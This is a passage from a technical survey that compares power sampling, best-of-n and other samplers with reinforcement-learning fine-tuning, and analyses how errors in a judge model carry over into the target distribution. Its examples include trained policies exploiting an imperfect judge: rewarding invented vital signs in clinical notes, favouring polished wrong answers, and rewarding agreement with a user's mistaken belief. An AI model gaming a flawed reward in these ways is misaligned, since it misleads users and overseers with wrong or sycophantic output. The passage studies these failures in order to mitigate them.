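| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

GRPO leads by 10 to 11 points, compared with 3 to 4 on the Qwen models in Karan and Du's experiment. Power sampling adds less here partly because the baseline temperature of 0.6 already sharpens the output somewhat. The different models and training problems may explain the rest of the difference. Whether power sampling "matches reinforcement learning" seems to depend on how good the trained model is.

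On the harder problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, power sampling gave no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 problems and 13.8 per cent on the 2025 problems. Ordinary sampling scored 10.0 and 9.6 per cent, and GRPO scored about 23 per cent on both. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so power sampling, which gives more weight to likely text, tends to keep it.

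Zhang and colleagues then asked where the trained model's advantage comes from. Their decoder, RL-Replace, runs both models at every token. If the two models have the same top token, it samples from the original model, and if they differ, it uses the trained model's top token. On 120 AIME problems, RL-Replace took about 4 per cent of its tokens from the trained model and scored 18.4 per cent, compared with 10.0 for the original model and 19.3 for the trained one. Forcing the original model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. Where the models later disagreed, using the original model's top token recovered much less than using the trained model's.

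The small number of tokens that matter is consistent with the original model already having most of the required ability. But the original model ranks the useful tokens below its top choice, so sharpening each next-token distribution would make them rarer. The power distribution can in principle favour such a token when the token's continuations are more concentrated. However, GRPO does not seem to have produced the power distribution here, because the trained model's AIME responses averaged about 6,500 tokens, twice as many as the original model's, while the power distribution strongly favours short responses.

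### Two targets and two kinds of error

All these comparisons mix whether a policy or sampler reaches its own target distribution with whether the two targets are equally accurate. Power sampling targets $\pi_\alpha$, while a model trained under a KL penalty with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different target. That target multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by $e^{1/\beta}$ but keeps its relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones.

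Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.4 and three others with probability 0.2 each. At $\alpha = 4$ the power distribution gives the first answer 84 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. If only that answer is right, the power distribution is therefore 84 per cent accurate, similar to the 93 per cent accuracy of the target for correct answers at $\beta = 1/3$. If it is wrong and the other three are right, the power distribution is 16 per cent accurate and the target for correct answers is 97 per cent accurate. In that case, even a perfect sampler for the power distribution would be far less accurate than a mediocre approximation of the other target.

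Write $a_{\text{trained}}$ and $a_{\text{sampler}}$ for the measured accuracies, $a_{\text{correct}}$ for that of the correct-answer target and $a_\alpha$ for that of the power distribution. The measured gap splits into

$$a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{sampler}} = (a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{correct}}) + (a_{\text{correct}} - a_\alpha) + (a_\alpha - a_{\text{sampler}}).$$

The first bracket is the training error, the second is the difference between the targets, and the third is the sampler's error. A benchmark measures only their sum. The collapse to short answers suggests that the third bracket is large and negative on base models, because the samplers are more accurate than their target distribution. Karan and Du's close scores therefore do not show that the targets are similar, and Zhang and colleagues' wide gap does not show that GRPO reached its target.

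Mittal and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the target, because they used one reinforcement-learning method and changed only the reward and the penalty. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 to 66.9 per cent, where it stayed until training ended, while sharpening peaked at 63.5 per cent and then collapsed. When they added a reward for correct answers to the power distribution, giving that reward more weight improved accuracy and stability. With a 4-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers beat every form of sharpening, and Karan and Du's sampler did worse than ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues did not measure how far the trained models were from either target, so some of the difference may come from how easy each target is to learn.

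A fair comparison of sampling and reinforcement learning would give both the same reward. If the reward is correctness, the sampler needs a verifier. On training problems with known answers, rejection sampling can then draw exactly from the reference model's distribution restricted to correct responses. On a new problem, there is no known answer to check against. A power sampler has only the original model's likelihoods, whereas a trained policy can apply what it learned from the problems with known answers.

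## Whether the target is worth reaching

The judge's score, which the previous sections took as the definition of a good response, is only a proxy for correctness or for what an expert would say. A sampler that reaches the target fully reproduces every error in the judge's scores, so a policy that falls short of the target can be better than the target. This protection is unreliable because the shortfall is unrelated to where the judge is wrong. A larger β, a cap on how much any response's probability can grow, and expert labels on the right responses are more dependable safeguards.

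### How a judge's errors reach the target

Let $r_{\text{true}}(y)$ be the score an expert would give, and let $e(y) = r(y) - r_{\text{true}}(y)$ be the judge's error. The weight then splits into two factors:

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

So the judge's target is the expert's target, built from $r_{\text{true}}$, multiplied by $\exp(e(y)/\beta)$ and renormalised. Overrating a response by 2 nats multiplies its odds by 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

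With log-likelihood rewards, no weight exceeds 1, so no response can become more than $1/Z$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. If a verdict judge at $\lambda = \beta = 1$ approves half of the reference model's responses, an error by the judge can at most double a response's probability. When the judge scores the response itself, $1/Z$ can be so large that the cap barely limits how much a response's probability can grow.

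The loss identity from the first section also applies to the expert's scores, so a policy's shortfall on the expert's objective is β times its KL divergence from the expert's target. Moving closer to the judge's target therefore helps on the expert's objective only to the extent that it brings the policy closer to the expert's target. Suppose that in the four-response example the judge gives *ad* a probability of 0.72, but an expert would give it 0.08 and agrees with the judge on the other responses. At $\beta = 1$ the expert's target produces *ad* only 3 per cent of the time.

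| Distribution | Probability of *ad* | KL to judge's target | KL to expert's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.050 | 0.249 | 0.126 |
| Judge's target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.234 | 0 | 0.281 |
| Policy that nearly drops *ad* | 0.001 | 0.260 | 0.029 |
| Policy that overproduces *ad* | 0.570 | 0.260 | 1.279 |
| Judge's target, $\beta = 2$ | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.089 |

Sampling exactly from the judge's target is worse here than sampling from the unmodified model. The policy that nearly drops *ad* does much better than either. The policy that overproduces *ad* is equally far from the target but does far worse than everything else in the table. Both policies keep the other three responses in the target's proportions, so they differ only in whether they produce *ad* less or more often than the target does.

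When the responses that the judge overrates are rare, training tends to miss the target in a way that helps, because it cannot reinforce responses the policy never generates. A small batch of samples may not include them either. This protection weakens as developers use more compute, and it can disappear abruptly once a policy finds an overrated response and starts to repeat it. It also does not protect against the judge's errors on common responses.

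Raising β to 2 replaces every weight with its square root, which reduces the judge's overrating of *ad* from ninefold to threefold. A developer can compute this effect before drawing any samples. Raising β also weakens the judge's correct ratings, so *bd*, which the judge and the expert both rate low, becomes three times as common.

### When more judge likelihood means more quality

Whether a stronger judge helps depends on a covariance. As $1/\beta$ increases, the logarithm of the target probability of $y$ changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$. Multiplying this by $\pi^*(y)\,r_{\text{true}}(y)$ and summing over responses gives

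$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_{\text{true}},\, r).$$

Tomihari and Sato prove this for the power distribution, but the same derivation works for any judge. True quality improves with strength as long as, among responses drawn from the current target, those the judge prefers are also better on average. Agreement between the judge and true quality on reference samples guarantees improvement only for the first small increase in strength, because each increase shifts the target toward responses on which the judge may be untested.

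Suppose a reference model gives wrong answers 60 per cent of the time, right answers 39 per cent, and polished but wrong answers 1 per cent. The judge's probability for the verdict "correct" is 0.1 for the wrong answers, 0.5 for the right ones, and 0.9 for the polished but wrong ones.

| $\beta$ | Right | Polished but wrong | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39% | 1% | 0.374 |
| 1 | 74% | 3% | 0.255 |
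| 0.5 | 87% | 7% | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 33% | −0.129 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | −0.052 |

Accuracy peaks at 88 per cent, at $\beta \approx 0.43$, where the covariance is zero. As $\beta$ falls to that value, the judge mainly removes ordinary wrong answers. Few of those are left by then, so lowering $\beta$ further mostly replaces right answers with polished wrong ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ a perfect sampler would be far less accurate than the untrained model. The collapse of Power-RLOO to very short answers may be a real case of better optimisation leading to worse output.

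Tomihari and Sato tested the condition on MATH-500 with artificial rewards whose correlation with the model's own likelihood ranged from positive to negative. The change in each reward under power sampling grew roughly linearly with the covariance. As a control, they ran the sampler on a network with random weights. Average log-likelihood rose from $-13.4$ to $-12.4$ nats per token, while accuracy stayed at zero. If every response is wrong, true quality is constant, so its covariance with likelihood is zero.

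They also show that if quality lies between 0 and 1, a policy that misses the target loses at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)/2}$ in quality. A target-to-policy KL of 0.02 nats, for example, lowers quality by at most 10 percentage points. The bound comes from total variation distance, which is symmetric, so it also limits how much a policy can gain by missing the target. For the 1.32 nats between PPO and its target on toxic stories, the bound allows a difference of 81 points in either direction, which is almost no constraint.

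### Choosing the strength of selection

The same rise and fall occurs when a judge selects among finished responses. Khalaf and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more responses a judge compares, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because the judge scored it too high.

Their simplest example can be solved exactly. The judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward of a response with score $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which is highest at $u = 12/13$ and falls to zero at the top. Best-of-$n$ then has an average true reward proportional to

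$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}.$$

On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the result is 0.19 on average with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, and 0.27 with 100. The judge's own score keeps rising from one draw to 100.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too general. Suppose a response is good if its score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-2 then returns a good response 22 per cent of the time, best-of-8 only 9 per cent, and best-of-255 about 70 per cent, after which the share falls again. The average true reward does have a single peak, under both best-of-$n$ and the target, if true reward rises and then falls as the judge's score increases. That is a natural assumption for a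 judge that is reliable except at the very highest scores.

Their method for choosing the strength, HedgeTune, looks for the peak. It needs a set of responses with scores from both the judge and the true reward, which could come from experts or from a model too expensive for everyday use. It converts the judge's scores to quantiles $u$, then finds the strength at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-$n$, whose density is $nu^{n-1}$, the condition is

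$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

HedgeTune treats $n$ as continuous, solves the equation numerically and rounds the answer. For soft best-of-$n$, it fixes the number of draws and adjusts β until the within-batch covariance between true reward and judge quantile averages zero over many batches. This is the finite-batch form of the covariance condition.

One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and a judge that agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the order was reversed. Even with the reversal confined to the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-$n$ with a tuned β achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around 50 draws onwards. A more realistic test used judges with 44 million parameters, trained to imitate a larger preference model on between 10,000 and 80,000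 comparisons. For some judges, a quarter of the labels were flipped. The test used 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning either $n$ or β recovered the peak. When a judge disagreed with the true reward from the start, the reference model itself was the best choice. The "true" reward in this test was also a model, and its errors were not measured.

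Tuning β can fail because the polished wrong answers that make it necessary are rare. In the three-answer example, a calibration set of 100 reference responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains none, accuracy appears to keep improving as β shrinks, so tuning leads to the strongest selection available.

### Pessimistic sampling

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* asks how well any method can do with a judge whose mean squared error on reference responses is $\varepsilon^2$. The answer depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the reference model represents a better policy $\pi_c$ that one would like to match:

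$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\left[\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

$C$ is the quantity $\rho$ from importance reweighting, with $\pi_c$ in place of the target. A large $C$ means that the good policy relies on responses the reference model rarely gives, and even a large judge error on those responses adds little to $\varepsilon^2$. The paper proves that for any selection method, however many draws it uses, there are problems on which its true reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ lower than that of $\pi_c$.

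Best-of-$n$ does not always achieve this rate. With more draws, the batch is more likely to contain a response as good as $\pi_c$'s, and the loss from missing one shrinks roughly as $C/n$. But best-of-$n$ can make any response up to $n$ times as probable, so the loss from judge errors can grow as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. With the best $n$, the total loss is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, compared with $\varepsilon$ for an optimal method. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Tuned best-of-$n$ also achieves the better rate if the *largest* ratio of $\pi_c$'s probabilities to the reference model's is small, and not just the average ratio.

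The paper's alternative changes the penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ from 1, so it punishes large increases in probability much more severely than KL does. With penalty strength $\eta$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\eta}\right),$$

where the threshold $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially, and responses that score below $c$ disappear. The sampler draws a batch, solves for the $c$ that makes the average weight 1, then runs ordinary rejection sampling with these weights. For scores between 0 and $R$ it needs on the order of $R/\eta$ draws, whereas exponential weights can require $\exp(R/\beta)$. With a suitable $\eta$ it achieves the optimal rate, and for a fixed $\eta$ its guarantee does not deteriorate as draws are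 added. The paper notes that the KL target can miss this rate whatever the value of β.

In the three-answer example, if the reward is the judge's raw probability, the KL target is right at most 72 per cent of the time for any β. The chi-squared optimum with $\eta = 0.164$ is right 95 per cent of the time. Its threshold of 0.1 eliminates the ordinary wrong answers, and it gives a polished wrong answer only twice the weight of a right one. With a poor choice of $\eta$, such as 0.02, polished wrong answers still make up 22 per cent of the output.

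The paper compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four judges. Each cell gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference model, first for the pessimistic sampler and then for best-of-8,192:

| Judge (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
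| Llama (3 billion) | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

GSM8K is school mathematics, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. With the weakest judge, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single ordinary response on two of the three tests. The pessimistic sampler did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and was less than one point worse in the others. However, the margins of error on MMLU and MATH are about 4 to 6 points. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because the paper reports the best $\eta$ but a fixed and very large $n$.

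Whether best-of-$n$ is close to optimal depends on the measure of success. Sriraman and Block's reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), measures success by win rate against the reference model instead of average true reward, and the judge's error by the share of response pairs it puts in the wrong order instead of squared error. By these measures, tuned best-of-$n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared sampler can be worse than a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor. Too large an $n$ still does harm, because the loss from misordered pairs can grow in proportion to $n$.

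Their remedy is to draw $N$ responses and return a random one from the best $N/M$. As $N$ grows, the output approaches the reference model restricted to its top-scoring $1/M$, so no response becomes more than about $M$ times as probable. Extra draws improve the approximation without strengthening the selection. In the three-answer example, keeping the top 40 per cent gives 97.5 per cent accuracy, keeping the top 10 per cent gives 90 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent gives zero, so the method still depends on choosing a suitable $M$.

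All these methods treat unusual responses alike, whether or not the judge is reliable on them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared sampler too conservative for this reason and penalise responses individually. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K training problems. They then subtract the network's prediction error on each new response from its score, because a large error suggests that the response is unfamiliar to the judge.

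With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, plain best-of-$n$ on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 at 512 draws. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 and ended at 81.1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks outside the penalty's training data, plain best-of-$n$ fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7, and the penalised version fell from 18.5 to 11.0. Choosing by the penalty alone, which measures how ordinary a response looks, ended ahead of both methods that used the judge's score, on BIG-Bench Hard (at 22.1 per cent) and on MATH-500.

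### Where expert labels do most good

A developer can also correct the judge instead of distrusting it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a small number of responses for experts to label before training begins. The usual choice is a sample from the current model. If the judge is wrong only on rare responses, it will agree closely with the experts on that sample, and optimisation will then make the rare responses common. In the three-answer example, it takes an average of 100 draws from the reference model to get a polished wrong answer, but only three from the judge's target at $\beta = 0.2$.

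Their analysis bounds the damage that remains after correction. Let $\ell$ be the distribution from which the labelled responses come and $\hat r$ the corrected score. If training reaches the target for $\hat r$ exactly, its shortfall on the expert's objective is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C(\ell)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\ell}(r_{\text{true}} - \hat r).$$

The variance is the error that remains on responses like those the experts labelled. The factor $C(\ell)$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_f(y)$ to $\ell(y)$ over all responses $y$ and all plausible scores $f$, where $\pi_f$ is the target that $f$ would produce. It is large if some plausible target concentrates on responses that $\ell$ rarely supplies.

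The distribution that minimises $C(\ell)$ is the *envelope*, which takes each response's highest probability under any plausible target and rescales the results to sum to one. For every response $y$, $\max_f \pi_f(y)$ is at most $C(\ell)\,\ell(y)$. Summing over responses shows that $C(\ell)$ is at least the sum of these maxima, and for the envelope it equals this sum.

Dandapanthula and colleagues count a score as plausible if its difference from the judge's has a standard deviation of at most $\tau$ under the judge's target and a range of at most $S$. The envelope then depends only on $a = \pi^*(y)$, the response's probability under the judge's target. It is proportional to $a\,k(a)$, with

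$$k(a) = \frac{1}{a + (1-a)\,e^{-\sigma(a)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(a) = \min\left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},\ S\right).$$

Rejection sampling draws from the judge's target and accepts each response with probability $e^{-S/\beta}k(a)$. With $\tau = \beta = 1$ and $S = 3$, it accepts 9 per cent of draws of a response that makes up half the target, and 98 per cent of draws of one that makes up a thousandth of it, so the experts see more of the target's rarer responses. Rejection sampling can be slow when $e^{S/\beta}$ is large. An alternative is to fine-tune a model with a bonus of $\beta\log k(a)$ added to the judge's score.

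For long texts, every $a$ is tiny. Unless $S/\beta$ is comparable to a text's negative log-probability, the sampler accepts almost everything and the envelope is nearly the judge's target. Most of the benefit then comes from labelling what the judge likes instead of what the model usually writes. Dandapanthula and colleagues find that the extra reweighting matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad response by different amounts.

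In their first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. It rewarded recorded vital signs, including ones the model had invented. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians, and a second GPT-5.6 model rewrote the judge's instructions on the basis of just eight labelled notes. After 128 updates of DPO, averaged over three runs, the results were:

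| Source of labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The difference in quality between the last two rows has a 95 per cent interval of 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope labels prevented the harm, but the trained model's notes were almost no better than the untrained model's.

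The second experiment tests the target itself. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The only possible responses were the correct answer and the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the target exactly. The untrained model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, the judge's exact target was wrong 37.7 per cent of the time, and imperfect training caused none of that error.

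They then replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever a label was available. After 256 draws from the reference model, the error was still above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of the draws were correct answers. After 256 draws from the envelope, it was 2.1 per cent. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the reference model.

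The theory assumes that training reaches the target exactly and that the expert's scores lie within the plausible set, which a developer typically cannot verify. If training on the corrected judge stops short of the target, the bound does not cover the resulting policy. If the developer looks for errors using a policy trained on the original judge, that policy may have missed the responses that need labels. An exact sampler is better suited to this search, and its samples can be useful to check even if the distribution would be harmful to deploy.

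### What one can inspect

A sampler leaves the reference model unchanged and computes a weight for each candidate. A developer can record each judge's score for every response, including those the sampler rejected, and trace an odd output to the judge that scored it highly. If an expert finds one of several judges unreliable, the developer can remove that judge's term from the stored log-weights and see which candidates would have had the highest weights without it.

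The same record can be used to change β without generating new samples. In the three-answer example, 1,000 stored reference draws would be enough to estimate every row of the table, though they would be equivalent to about 625 exact samples at $\beta = 1$ and only about 12 at $\beta = 0.1$. A trained policy normally requires another training run for each new β or corrected judge.

A weight shows how strongly the judge favoured a response, but not whether that judgement was correct. Sequential Monte Carlo is also less transparent than the other samplers because it can discard the opening of a response without the judge evaluating any completed version.

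A trained policy takes much less compute to run than a sampler, since it needs one ordinary pass per token and no judge. For a service that answers millions of requests, this saving can outweigh all other considerations. Distilling a sampler's output into a model saves the same compute. In both cases, the reweighting becomes part of the network's parameters and is no longer a separate step.

The developer can recover part of it if they have kept the reference model. The ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ shows how much more or less probable training has made a given response. But the ratio combines the influence of every judge with the effects of clipping, limited exploration and limited capacity, and the developer can't separate them from the ratio alone. The developer also sees the ratio only for responses that someone thinks to check.
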